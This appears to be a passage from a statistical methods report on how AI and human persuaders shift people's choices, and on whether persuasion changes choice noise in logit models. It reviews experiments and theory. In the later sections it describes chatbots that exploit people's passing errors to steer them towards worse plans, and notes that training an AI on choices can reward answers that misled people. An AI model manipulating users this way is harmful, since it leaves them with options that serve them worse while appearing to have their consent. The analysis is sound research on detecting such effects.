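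*The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) avoids pooling by fitting β separately for each player from the gates that player chose. But individual estimates are unstable when each person makes few choices. If someone chooses the better option every time, the maximum likelihood estimate of their β is infinite, because raising β always makes those choices more probable. A person with β = 1 who makes ten choices in which A's advantage is 3 has a 62% chance of choosing A every time.

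Hierarchical Bayesian fitting is a compromise between one β for everybody and a separate β for each person. The researcher starts with a prior distribution for the group's average and spread, and updates it with everyone's choices. The group's distribution also pulls extreme individual estimates toward the group average. If β averages 1 across the group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's choices alone give an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, the combined estimate is about 1.5. Estimates for people who made more choices move less. The fit gives a range of plausible values for every parameter, including the shift. With few choices per person, that range can depend heavily on the prior, so the researcher should refit the model with different priors.

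### Random answers

Some participants click without reading. A lapse rate ℓ allows for this by assuming that a share ℓ of choices is random:

P(A) = (1 − ℓ) × (logit probability of A) + ℓ/2.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version with a fixed lapse rate of 10%, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Ignoring lapses can badly distort the estimate of β. If everyone has β = 1 but answers at random 10% of the time, A's share is 70.8% at an advantage of 1 and 90.7% at an advantage of 3. The slope in log-odds between those points is 0.70, close to the 0.74 in the example's persuasion group.

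Lapses could therefore explain that group's choices without any change in β. A β of 1, a shift of 1.64 and a lapse rate of 22% also give shares of 38% and 73%. A third pair with an advantage of 5 would help to separate the explanations, because the model with lapses predicts that 86% will choose A, while the model with a lower β predicts 92%. The researcher could also include a few pairs in which one plan is better in every respect and the chatbot promotes neither, since mistakes on these will mostly be lapses.

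### Parameter recovery

Before collecting data, the researcher can check whether the planned experiment can estimate the shift and the noise. In this check, called parameter recovery, the researcher chooses true values for both. The researcher then simulates choices from those values with the planned number of people and pairs, fits the model to the simulated data, and repeats these two steps several hundred times. If the design works, the estimates will average close to the true values, and about 95% of the 95% intervals will contain those values.

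For the four cells, the standard errors above imply that estimates of δ should scatter around 1.23 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, and estimates of γ around −0.26 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Models in which people differ have no such simple formulas, so simulation is the practical way to check them. A simulation would show, for example, that ten easy choices per person are too few to estimate each person's β.

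Successful recovery shows only that the method works when the model is true. The researcher should also simulate people who don't behave as the model assumes and check the resulting estimates. In the earlier example, 32% of people followed the chatbot's advice and everyone else chose as before, but fitting a model with only a shift and a noise parameter gave an estimated fall in β from 1 to 0.31.

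### Predicting new choices

A model with enough parameters can fit the choices it was fitted to and still predict new ones badly. Held-out prediction checks for this by fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest. Holding out some people tests whether the model applies to others like them. Holding out a pair of plans tests whether it has the right relation between utility and choice. To support claims about persuasion in general, the researcher should hold out all the data from one persuader.

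Many studies report accuracy, the share of choices for which the model gave the higher probability to the option people chose. Accuracy contains almost no information about β. When A is ahead, the formula predicts A for any positive β, so a β of 1 and a β of 3 give the same accuracy. The average of −ln P for the options people chose differs between them, and lower scores are better. If 73.1% of people choose A, a prediction of 73.1% scores 0.58 and a prediction of 95.3% scores 0.86, although both have an accuracy of 73.1%.

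*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) tested predictions of human choices with new persuaders. In the study's phone game, a bot playing a travel agent tried to get people to accept a hotel. The bot had seven real reviews with scores and showed the player the text of one. The player earned a point for accepting a good hotel or refusing a bad one. Each bot followed a simple rule. For instance, one always showed the best review, and another showed the best review for good hotels and the worst for bad ones.

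The 245 players who finished the game made 87,204 choices. Shapira and colleagues trained their predictors on 210 people who had faced six of the bots, and tested them on 35 others who had faced a different six. A neural network that processes the rounds in order was right 82.6% of the time. Adding simulated players to the training data raised this to 83.6%. On the hardest choices, where 15 versions of the network gave conflicting predictions, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.8%.

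These simulated players were simple programs that combined trust in a bot that had been reliable, a reading of the review and random choice. They became more likely to make the right decision as they played. Without this improvement, the simulated data did not help. Training on simulated players alone gave an accuracy of 78.6%.

The result is encouraging for predicting choices under unfamiliar persuaders, but it provides little evidence about whether β stays the same, because the networks do not estimate a noise parameter and accuracy would be a poor test of one. The two groups also played in different months and met different bots, so the study can't show how much of the remaining error was due to new people and how much to new persuaders. All the bots chose among reviews that people had already written, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument for each listener.

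### Language models as simulated participants

Recruiting people is expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024 or earlier play the hotel game, then trained predictors on their choices. A predictor trained on 4,096 players generated by Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B was correct about 79.1% of the time on people it had not seen, better than one trained on 110 real players. This comparison used the same bots in training and testing.

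The probabilities were less reliable than the predicted choices. In the most accurate version, Shapira and colleagues trained a language model on the 110 people and then used it to generate players. The resulting predictor was 80.1% accurate, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 15 percentage points on average. Adding the real players' choices to the training data left accuracy unchanged and reduced this gap to 8 points. Such errors matter for estimating a shift because predicting 88% for choices that people make 73% of the time puts the log-odds too high by 1, almost as much as the whole shift in the four-cell example.

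The same study found that generated players were useful only when the language model was given their history with the bot. Giving it only the last round or two made its data worse for predicting people. Real players react to whether a bot's earlier recommendations proved reliable, so a model with one constant δ will not capture changes in trust when the same persuader makes several pitches.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated people more realistic by giving language models explicit formulas for changing their beliefs. The models played a court hearing evidence from trials at the Old Bailey in London. One formula was Grether's model:

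log-odds of guilt after the evidence = α × (log-odds before) + b × (log of the likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Perfect Bayesian updating has α = b = 1, and someone with b below 1 reacts too little to evidence. Cheng and colleagues write β for b, but this weight on evidence is unrelated to the noise in choices.

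They estimated α, b and a threshold for conviction by maximum likelihood for each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. They then gave the estimates to language models and compared the models' verdicts with the real ones in ten sessions. For five of the seven models, the estimates worked better than a description of the court's personality, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The other two, both Llama models, did about 2 points worse with the estimates.

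The ten sessions were among those used to estimate the parameters, so this was not held-out prediction. The parameters may also be hard to identify. Cheng and colleagues say they used prior odds of 1 in all but one experiment. With those odds, α has no effect on the first update, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it can be inferred from verdicts only if the court revises its belief in several steps.

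These simulated courts are also not ideal for parameter recovery, which requires participants whose parameters the researcher knows exactly. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to follow the formulas, but on parameter values outside the training range, the models' stated beliefs were still wrong by 17 to 23 percentage points on average. Drawing choices directly from the logit formula, which takes a few lines of code, avoids this error. Verdicts also followed stated beliefs closely in the strongest models and more loosely in smaller ones, so the β of a simulated person depends partly on which model is used.

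Language models also seem to be persuaded by different arguments than people are. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed its author's view. Eight language models played the author and judged each reply. Their judgments were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replies with material that was not in the original post made people more likely to change their view and the models less likely to.

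Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, because the models had no information about the authors beyond their posts. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well other people could have guessed. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the authors, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. Averaging over several models would not remove a shared error.

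The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author, it accepted about 80% of the replies. When it had to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted about 20% of the same replies (calculated from the published error rates). The difference is 2.7 log-odds, more than twice the shift in the four-cell example.

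## Testing whether the noise depends on the persuader

The four-cell example compares one chatbot with no chatbot. The claim that noise doesn't depend on the persuader is broader, since it also covers differences between persuaders, messages and promoted options. Researchers who study consumer and transport choices have methods for testing whether two sets of choices contain the same amount of noise. These methods also work for persuasion, as long as the analyst lets the shift δ differ between groups.

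### Comparing groups with a likelihood-ratio test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the usual procedure in 1993. Suppose one group talks to a chatbot and another to a salesperson, and both persuaders promote plan B. The analyst describes the plans by K attributes, such as the premium and the deductible, and fits three models:

1. Each group separately, with its own weights on the attributes and its own shift.
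2. Both groups together, with the same weights, a separate shift for each group, and a free ratio between the two groups' β.
3. The same as model 2, but with the ratio fixed at 1.

Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the log-likelihoods, where L₁ is the sum for the two separate fits. If the groups differ only in noise and shift, −2(L₂ − L₁) follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, because model 2 has K − 1 fewer parameters than model 1. A large value means the groups weigh the attributes differently, and the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst computes −2(L₃ − L₂), which has one degree of freedom, and rejects equal β at the 5% level if it is above 3.84.

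β multiplies every weight, so a change in β alone must change them all by the same factor. The analyst therefore has to compare the weights first. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the corresponding property for choices and calls it log-odds ratio invariance. For example, if people choose A over C with log-odds of 1 and D over C with log-odds of 2, a change in β that lowers the first figure to 0.5 must lower the second to 1, provided there is no fixed bias towards particular options. Plans that nobody promotes are especially useful for this check because δ does not affect the odds between them.

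A study of transport choices, *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, shows the procedure working as intended. It compared four versions of a survey that differed in whether the options had labels. The weights did not differ significantly, but the noise did, with a test statistic of 12.8 (12.4 when calculated from the printed log-likelihoods) against a critical value of 7.82 for four groups. If labels alone can change the noise, a ten-minute sales pitch might too.

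The procedure can also stop at the first comparison. In *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, participants in South Africa and Zimbabwe had different preferences, so the researchers could not test for a difference in noise. A chatbot that makes people care more about premiums would cause the same problem. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* compared choices between livestock markets before and after a reminder to pay attention. The difference in noise was not significant, even though such a reminder might be expected to make people more consistent. There was weak evidence (p < 0.1) that the weights had changed.

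In the four-cell example, the only measure of utility is plan A's stated advantage, so K is 1 and the analyst cannot check whether the weights are proportional. The test for equal β gives a statistic of 3.1, just short of significance. A model without the shift δ attributes all of the movement towards B to noise, and estimates that β fell from 1 to 0.24 instead of to 0.74.

A non-significant result does not establish that β is the same in both groups. To support that, the analyst should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. This takes far more data than the 1,600 choices in the four-cell example. If β is 1 in both groups and the shift is 1.23, the analyst would need about 22,000 independent choices for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below 0.1, even with the better-placed advantages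 of −1 and 1.

### Letting β depend on the persuader and the conversation

Comparing groups two at a time becomes unwieldy when persuaders also differ in tone and in how long they talk. The analyst can instead write β as a function of these features:

β = exp(b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × tone + b₃ × turns).

Here AI is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person, tone might be 1 for a discouraging persuader, and turns is the length of the conversation. The exponential keeps β positive. If b₃ is −0.05, ten extra turns reduce β by 39%. If the noise doesn't depend on the persuader, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are all zero.

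Davis, Burton and Kragt call this type of model a heteroscedastic conditional logit, and say it suits groups with the same preferences but different error variance. In a persuasion experiment, the model also has to let the shift depend on the persuader, tone and length. Otherwise a persuader that is just better at selling plan B may appear to change how consistently people choose.

The features also have to multiply the utility gap. Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment shows why. They had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 9, and the chatbot averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. This relates the rating to the size of the shift but gives no information about β, because the regression did not test whether investors with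 highly rated advisers responded less to the difference between the funds.

Their data could answer that question. For someone who invests x units per period, fund B's advantage before index growth is 0.06x − 4, which runs from −3.1 to 2. An analyst could fit

log-odds of B over A = a + β(0.06x − 4) + δr,

with a separate β and δ for each kind of adviser, where r is 1 when the adviser promotes B, −1 when the adviser promotes A and 0 without advice. The constant a allows for the general liking for B that investors showed without advice. Since investors chose x themselves, the analyst would also need to adjust for differences between large and small investors.

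Conversation length is hard to study because people choose how long to talk. Someone who can't tell the plans apart may ask more questions, in which case confusion causes the long conversation. Randomly limiting the number of turns would avoid this problem. The fund experiment provides little information about length because most investors sent only one message and few sent more than three.

Researchers measuring fatigue in long surveys have dealt with a similar problem. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach*, tested for fatigue by letting the amount of unexplained variation differ between parts of the data. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* estimated a separate noise level for each batch of questions and treated a decline in β towards the end as fatigue. A persuasion researcher could do the same with choices made after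 two, five and ten turns, but would need a control group that chose at the same times without persuasion. Otherwise, tiredness from choosing would look like an effect of the persuader.

Random assignment to persuaders matters because people already differ in β. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes arises because some people choose more randomly than others. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets personal characteristics help explain these differences. If careful people preferred human advisers, those advisers' clients would have a higher β before receiving any advice.

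A claim about persuaders in general also needs more than one chatbot and one salesperson. The analyst can treat each persuader's β as a draw from a distribution and estimate the spread of that distribution, which is zero if the noise does not depend on the persuader. With only two or three persuaders, the estimate will be very uncertain no matter how many people each one talks to.

### Checking whether promotion works equally in both directions

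Reversed promotion allows a check that needs only published shares. If A has a utility advantage of x, and promotion adds the same δ to whichever plan the chatbot promotes, then the log-odds of choosing A are

βx without advice, β′x + δ when the chatbot promotes A, and β′x − δ when it promotes B.

The average of the last two is β′x, because δ cancels out. If β has not changed, this average equals the log-odds without advice. Half the difference between the last two is δ.

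The table shows the results of this check for the choices in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment. The log-odds and intervals are this report's calculations from the published shares, assuming equal numbers of investors for each direction of promotion. Without advice, the log-odds of choosing the better fund were 0.56.

| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Average | Average minus 0.56 (95% interval) |
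|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 1.92 | −0.65 | 0.64 | 0.07 (−0.24 to 0.39) |
| Chatbot, bank's | 2.20 | −0.61 | 0.79 | 0.23 (−0.09 to 0.56) |
| Human, lay | 1.39 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 (−0.19 to 0.41) |
| Human, professional | 1.53 | −0.47 | 0.53 | −0.03 (−0.44 to 0.37) |

None of the averages differs significantly from the figure without advice, which appears to support a constant β. However, the intervals are wide, and the data for the neutrally presented chatbot are also compatible with a fall in β of about 40%.

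The agreement disappears when the investors are divided by which fund was better for them. The next table gives the log-odds of choosing fund B, again calculated from the published shares, for investors who had no advice or used the neutrally presented chatbot.

| Better fund | No advice | Chatbot promoted A | Chatbot promoted B | Average with chatbot | Shift towards A | Shift towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
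| A | 0.94 | −1.07 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 2.01 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.96 | −0.06 | 2.94 | 1.44 | 2.03 | 0.98 |

The average is 0.64 lower than the no-advice figure in the first group and 0.52 lower in the second, though the difference in the second group is not quite significant. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the chatbot shifted choices equally towards both funds would conclude from either row that it had lowered β. The chatbot moved people towards A by about 2 log-odds in both groups, but towards B by less than 1. The first table doesn't show this difference because promoting A counts as promoting the better fund for some investors and the worse fund for others.

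The shift towards A was the same size whether A was better or worse, so the better option having more good arguments for it does not explain this result. A more likely reason is that most investors already leaned towards B. When the chatbot argued for A, which had the lower purchase fee, it may have drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, whereas when it argued for B, it told them what they already thought.

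Shifts can also be unequal when people simply follow advice. If half the investors in each group did whatever the chatbot recommended and the rest ignored it, the shifts would be 1.5 towards A and 0.9 towards B in the first row, and 2.2 and 0.8 in the second. These are fairly close to the actual figures, even though the chatbot would have treated the two funds identically. Log-odds exaggerate the effect on the less popular fund because more people can switch to it.

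Differences between people can distort the check in the other direction. Suppose that without advice, half of a group has log-odds of 0 for plan A and half has log-odds of 4, so 74% choose A, which is 1.05 in log-odds. Promoting either plan moves everyone's log-odds by 2 toward that plan. The log-odds of the two promoted groups then average 1.37, which looks like a 30% rise in β. The shifts can also be unequal if the persuader has more good pitches for one option than the other, since choosing the best of N pitches adds ln N.

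Comparing the average log-odds at several utility gaps can distinguish a change in β from unequal shifts. Unequal shifts move the average by the same amount at every gap, while a change in β moves it more where the gap is larger. The two groups of investors allow a rough version of this comparison. Their log-odds of choosing B were 1.02 apart without advice, and their averages were 1.14 apart with the chatbot. A fall in β would have brought them closer together. But the standard error of the change is about 0.39, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall in β of around 60% to a rise of around 85%. Investors for whom B was better were also more financially literate and less averse to risk on average, so the groups differed in more than their utility gaps.

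### Measuring consistency without a utility function

All these methods assume the logit formula. Economists also measure consistency by checking only whether some set of preferences could explain a person's choices.

Suppose a health plan lets the woman spend $10 a month on dental and eye-care vouchers. In January a dental voucher costs $1 and an eye-care voucher $2, and she buys two dental and four eye-care. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys four dental and two eye-care. She could have bought February's combination in January for $8, so her January choice implies she preferred January's combination. But she could also have bought January's combination in February for $8, so her February choice implies the opposite. If she prefers more vouchers to fewer, no stable set of preferences can explain both choices.

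Her choices violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which rules out cycles of this kind. Choices from budgets satisfy it exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of each good could explain them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, review four measures of how far someone departs from it:

| Measure | What it records | The woman's score |
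|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | The share of each budget that can be counted without producing a contradiction | 0.80 |
| Houtman-Maks index | The largest share of choices that are consistent with one another | 0.50 |
| Money pump index | The share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradiction | 0.20 |
| Minimum cost index | The cheapest way to remove the contradiction, as a share of total spending | 0.10 |

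Higher scores mean more consistent choices for the first two measures and less consistent choices for the last two.

These measures are useful for studying persuasion because a person's tastes can change without affecting them. If a chatbot convinces the woman that dental care is more important, she can buy more dental vouchers every month and still be consistent, but if it only confuses her, her choices will contradict each other more often. A researcher could therefore have people talk to a chatbot, a salesperson or nobody, then give each person about 20 budgets and compare the groups' scores.

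Counting how often people reverse a repeated choice would not have this advantage, because a shift in utility can also change that count. If a chatbot shifts utility towards B until people who chose A 73% of the time are indifferent, the share who reverse their choice rises from 39% to 50% even though β stays the same.

The chatbot must promote the same thing throughout. Suppose plans A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1.5 and 1, and promotion adds 1. The woman chooses B over A when the chatbot promotes B, C over B when it promotes C, and A over C when it promotes nothing. Her choices are circular, although she made no random errors. A chatbot that gradually changes her mind while she works through the budgets could have the same effect, so she should make all her choices after the conversation.

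Consistency scores also don't carry over well from one setting to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the supermarket purchases of 1,055 people with 22 investment decisions they made in an experiment. People's consistency in the supermarket did not predict their consistency in the experiment, whichever measure the researchers used. In a second experiment, scores for three different tasks were moderately correlated. A persuasion study should therefore measure consistency with the same task in every group. It should also use budgets that make contradictions easy to produce, because even random choices can satisfy GARP when the budgets rarely overlap. None of the scores is an estimate of β, so a researcher cannot use one to correct an estimated shift.

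### What the Pepper experiment found about β

The experiment by Roth and colleagues with the robot Pepper is the most direct evidence so far on whether a machine's words affect the noise, although the robot never promoted a gate. Across all 40 players, the fitted β was 13% lower when the robot discouraged them than when it encouraged them (0.51 against 0.58).

Among the players who later returned for a second session, the first-session difference in β was reversed, with the discouraged group higher (0.39 against 0.23). There were probably only about ten of these players, judging by the degrees of freedom in other tests.

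Roth and colleagues reported no significance test for β. Fifteen of the 20 encouraged players and 16 of the 20 discouraged players won more points than the robot, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The remarks did significantly affect how people felt about the game and the robot. These results show that the remarks worked as encouragement and discouragement, but not that the remarks changed how consistently people chose.

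A simple test would be to shuffle the labels "encouraged" and "discouraged" among the 40 players several thousand times, refit β to each shuffled group, and count how often the two groups' β values differ by at least as much as those of the actual groups. This treats players rather than rounds as the independent units, because each player's 35 choices reflect the same person's habits.

Roth and colleagues also estimated how much weight players gave to a gate's reward, its penalty and the chance of a guard. If discouragement had only lowered β, all three weights should have shrunk by the same factor. The discouraged group's weight on the reward was 17% smaller than the encouraged group's, its weight on the chance of a guard was 10% smaller, and its weight on the penalty was 16% larger. Without standard errors, we can't tell whether these differences are real, but they don't match the uniform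 shrinkage expected from a change in noise alone.

The experiment also lacked a group that played with a silent robot. Twelve players thought that distracting them was one of its aims, and an earlier group who played online without a robot had a β of 0.77. Talking may therefore have lowered β whatever the robot said. But the online players earned money for good choices, while Roth and colleagues' players received a fixed payment, which could also explain the difference.

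### Persuasive explanations and differently worded advice

Experiments in which people receive advice on many similar decisions could provide better estimates. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge 20 cases each. Some judged whether a student would pass a course, and others judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

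People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with a persuasive explanation was just short of significant, and an extremely persuasive explanation had no larger effect than these two. Accuracy did not change significantly. In exploratory analyses, people relied more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and became worse at telling the two cases apart.

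The increase in both cases suggests that the explanations shifted people towards the AI's answer. If people already followed correct predictions more than half the time, explanations that only made them less consistent would have lowered that rate.

It is less clear whether β also fell. Suppose that without an explanation, people follow 80% of correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones. If an explanation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of following either kind, these figures rise to 87% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, so people seem less discerning even though β and the gap in log-odds are unchanged. Marusich and colleagues compared percentages and did not fit a choice model. They collected 20 judgments from each person, which is enough data to fit one and test whether explanations reduce the difference in log-odds between following correct and wrong predictions.

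Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to answer. They might have been confused, or they might have been checking the AI's claims more carefully, which could raise β.

Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, did fit a model with noise parameters. In the first experiment, 38 students made 100 choices between a green and a blue card, with advice from a program that was right 60% of the time. The program either told them which card would win a reward or which card would cause a loss. Chang's model combines two sources of choice:

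P(advised card) = ω × (probability based on trust in the adviser) + (1 − ω) × (probability based on experience with the cards).

Each probability on the right comes from a logit formula with its own β, and ω is the weight on advice. This is evidently what the published formula was meant to be, since as printed it can produce negative probabilities. Students chose the advised card 78% of the time when the advice was positive and 70% when it was negative, with estimated weights of 0.18 and 0.12 respectively. In a second experiment, positive wording had more weight when students could win money, and negative wording had slightly more when they could lose it.

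Chang compared the weights and learning rates between wordings, but not the noise parameters. Comparing the weights is not enough, because in the model either a lower ω or a lower β in the part based on trust can produce weaker reliance on advice. If trust gives a 90% chance of following the adviser, reducing ω from 0.18 to 0.12 weakens the adviser's influence by a third, and so does reducing that β by 46%.

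The weights are hard to reconcile with the choices. If an adviser is right 60% of the time, even someone whose experience always identified the winning card would agree with the adviser in only 60% of rounds. With ω at 0.18, the advised card could then be chosen in at most 67% of rounds (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.60), but students chose it in 78%. The abstract also gives 74 participants for the second experiment while the text gives 39, and the learning rates in the first experiment differ in the opposite direction from the one stated. The behavioural finding that wording affects how often people follow advice is therefore more secure than the explanation of how it does so.

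### Which parts of the assumption have been tested

The assumption that β does not depend on the persuader has had the least direct testing. Greubel, Hackenburg, Maier and their colleagues all compared shares or averages between AI and human persuaders or advisers, but did not fit a separate β for each. The symmetry check shows no sign that β differed between chatbots and human advisers in the fund experiment, although it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter.

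On message content, Roth and colleagues' estimates for a robot's tone are too imprecise to show an effect or rule one out. Marusich and colleagues' results are compatible with both a constant β and a lower one.

Choices shifted by different amounts depending on which of the two funds the persuader promoted, so an analyst should estimate a separate δ for each promoted option. The shifts don't show whether β is the same for both, because each investor chose only once.

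The assumption also requires the errors to keep the same distribution, and none of these studies tested that. A persuader might leave most people's choices alone but cause a few people to make large mistakes, and a single β cannot describe that pattern. Pairs in which one plan is far better than the other would reveal it, because a logit model predicts almost no mistakes there.

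## What goes wrong when the noise is wrongly assumed fixed

Experiments have not settled whether persuasion changes β, so many analysts assume that it doesn't. If they are wrong, the error distorts the fitted utilities. A researcher measuring persuasion may then misjudge what people want, and a company that trains an AI on people's choices may reward the answers that misled them. Some mathematical guarantees about users who talk to AIs with their own interests also rely on this assumption.

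### Confusion that looks like persuasion

Suppose everyone in a group gets 1 more unit of utility from plan A than from plan B, and β = 2, so 88% choose A. A long conversation then lowers β to 0.5 and changes nothing else, and 62% choose A. An analyst who keeps β at 2 will wrongly conclude that A's utility advantage has fallen by 0.75 units, to 0.25.

The analyst will also misjudge the harm. The average utility people lose equals the share who choose the worse plan multiplied by how much worse it is for them.

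| | Choose B | A's advantage | Average utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 12% | 1 | 0.12 |
| After it, in fact | 38% | 1 | 0.38 |
| After it, according to the analyst | 38% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The conversation tripled the average loss, but the analyst concludes that it reduced the loss, because people who choose B seem to be giving up very little. The analyst also underestimates the risk to people with strong preferences. If A's advantage is 3, the analyst's model predicts that 1% will choose B, but 18% actually will.

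In a mixed group, the analysis can miss the effect entirely. Suppose half the group prefers A by 1 and the other half prefers B by 1. The share choosing B is 50% both before and after the conversation, so an analyst who assumes β is fixed finds no shift. Yet the share of people who choose the plan they like less has risen from 12% to 38%.

### Steering that looks like consent

A persuader can also exploit people's errors while β stays the same. In the earlier example of a chatbot that always picks the most effective of its five pitches, plan A has an advantage of 1, β is 1, and the chatbot raises B's share from 27% to 65%. This adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the log-odds of B. An analyst who treats that as a change of taste will conclude that people now prefer B by 0.61 units, and that most of them got what they wanted.

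If the errors are passing moods or lapses of attention, tastes have not changed, and 65% of people now have a plan worth 1 unit less to them. The average loss has risen from 0.27 to 0.65, but the analyst calculates 0.21.

But the errors also contain unmeasured preferences. If the woman travels a lot, B may suit her better than her recorded preferences suggest, because it covers her abroad. Asking people to choose again a week later, without the chatbot, would give some evidence of whether their tastes changed. About 65% should choose B again if their tastes have changed for good, but only about 27% if the chatbot exploited passing errors. A return to 27% would not be conclusive, because a real change of taste can also fade.

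In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, people chose the adversary's target 70% of the time although both squares had the same number of rewards. Someone who saw only the choices would infer that people liked the target better.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function, a numerical description of what they want. By this definition, a chatbot manipulates people if it exploits their passing errors, but not if it tells them about something they value. Applying the definition requires knowing what people want, which their choices alone do not reveal.

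### Why choices alone cannot reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the person wants into actions, and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So even an observer who could predict everything a person does could not rule out any account of what that person wants.

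One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst action.

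Each explanation takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has an alternative that is about as simple, with both the wants and the planner reversed. In the logit model, reversing the signs of both β and the utilities produces this alternative.

These results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

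Inferring preferences requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observations of behaviour cannot supply. Using stated preferences as utilities is one such assumption, because it treats what people said before the persuasion as a better guide to what they want than what they chose afterwards. Once researchers have made that assumption, they can use choices at several utility gaps to test whether β is constant. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. People must therefore already share some normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify.

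### A guarantee for users who talk to several AIs

In theoretical work, a fixed β can be part of a proof. Collina and colleagues ask whether a user can do well by talking to several AIs when none of them shares her interests. Let U_i(a, y) be the utility that the company behind AI i gets if the user takes action a when the state of the world is y, and let u(a, y) be the user's own utility. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The main condition, which they call approximate market alignment, is that there are weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

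|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities nearly matches the user's, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages a convex hull. For the doctor whose AI models come from drug companies, suppose there are two drugs, and each manufacturer's utility is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its drug. The equal-weighted average of the two utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes, so the condition holds with ε = 0 even though both manufacturers are biased.

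To test whether averaging helps, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films using 100 versions of a prompt. The best weighted average predicted human ratings with 71% lower squared error than the best single version. This supports the market condition, but it isn't evidence about how people choose after talking to an AI.

In the version of the theory with noisy choice, the user honestly reports her current estimates to every AI and then chooses by the logit formula. Collina and colleagues write λ for β and keep it fixed, so the conversations affect her choice only through her beliefs. They also assume, roughly, that what she knows and what the AIs know overlap, so that neither is useful only in combination with the other. In every Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own AI, her expected utility is then at least

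OPT − 2ε − (estimation error) − ln|A|/λ.

OPT is the utility she would get from always choosing the best action with all the information that she and the AIs have, and |A| is the number of actions. The last term is an upper limit on the utility she loses by choosing noisily instead of always taking the action she believes is best. Because λ is in the denominator, the limit doubles if persuasion halves λ:

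| Number of actions | Limit at λ = 10 | Limit at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

With ten actions and λ = 5, she could lose nearly half the range of utility to noise. The actual loss is usually smaller than this limit, but halving λ can more than double it. With two actions whose utilities differ by 0.3, lowering λ from 10 to 5 raises the loss from 0.014 to 0.055.

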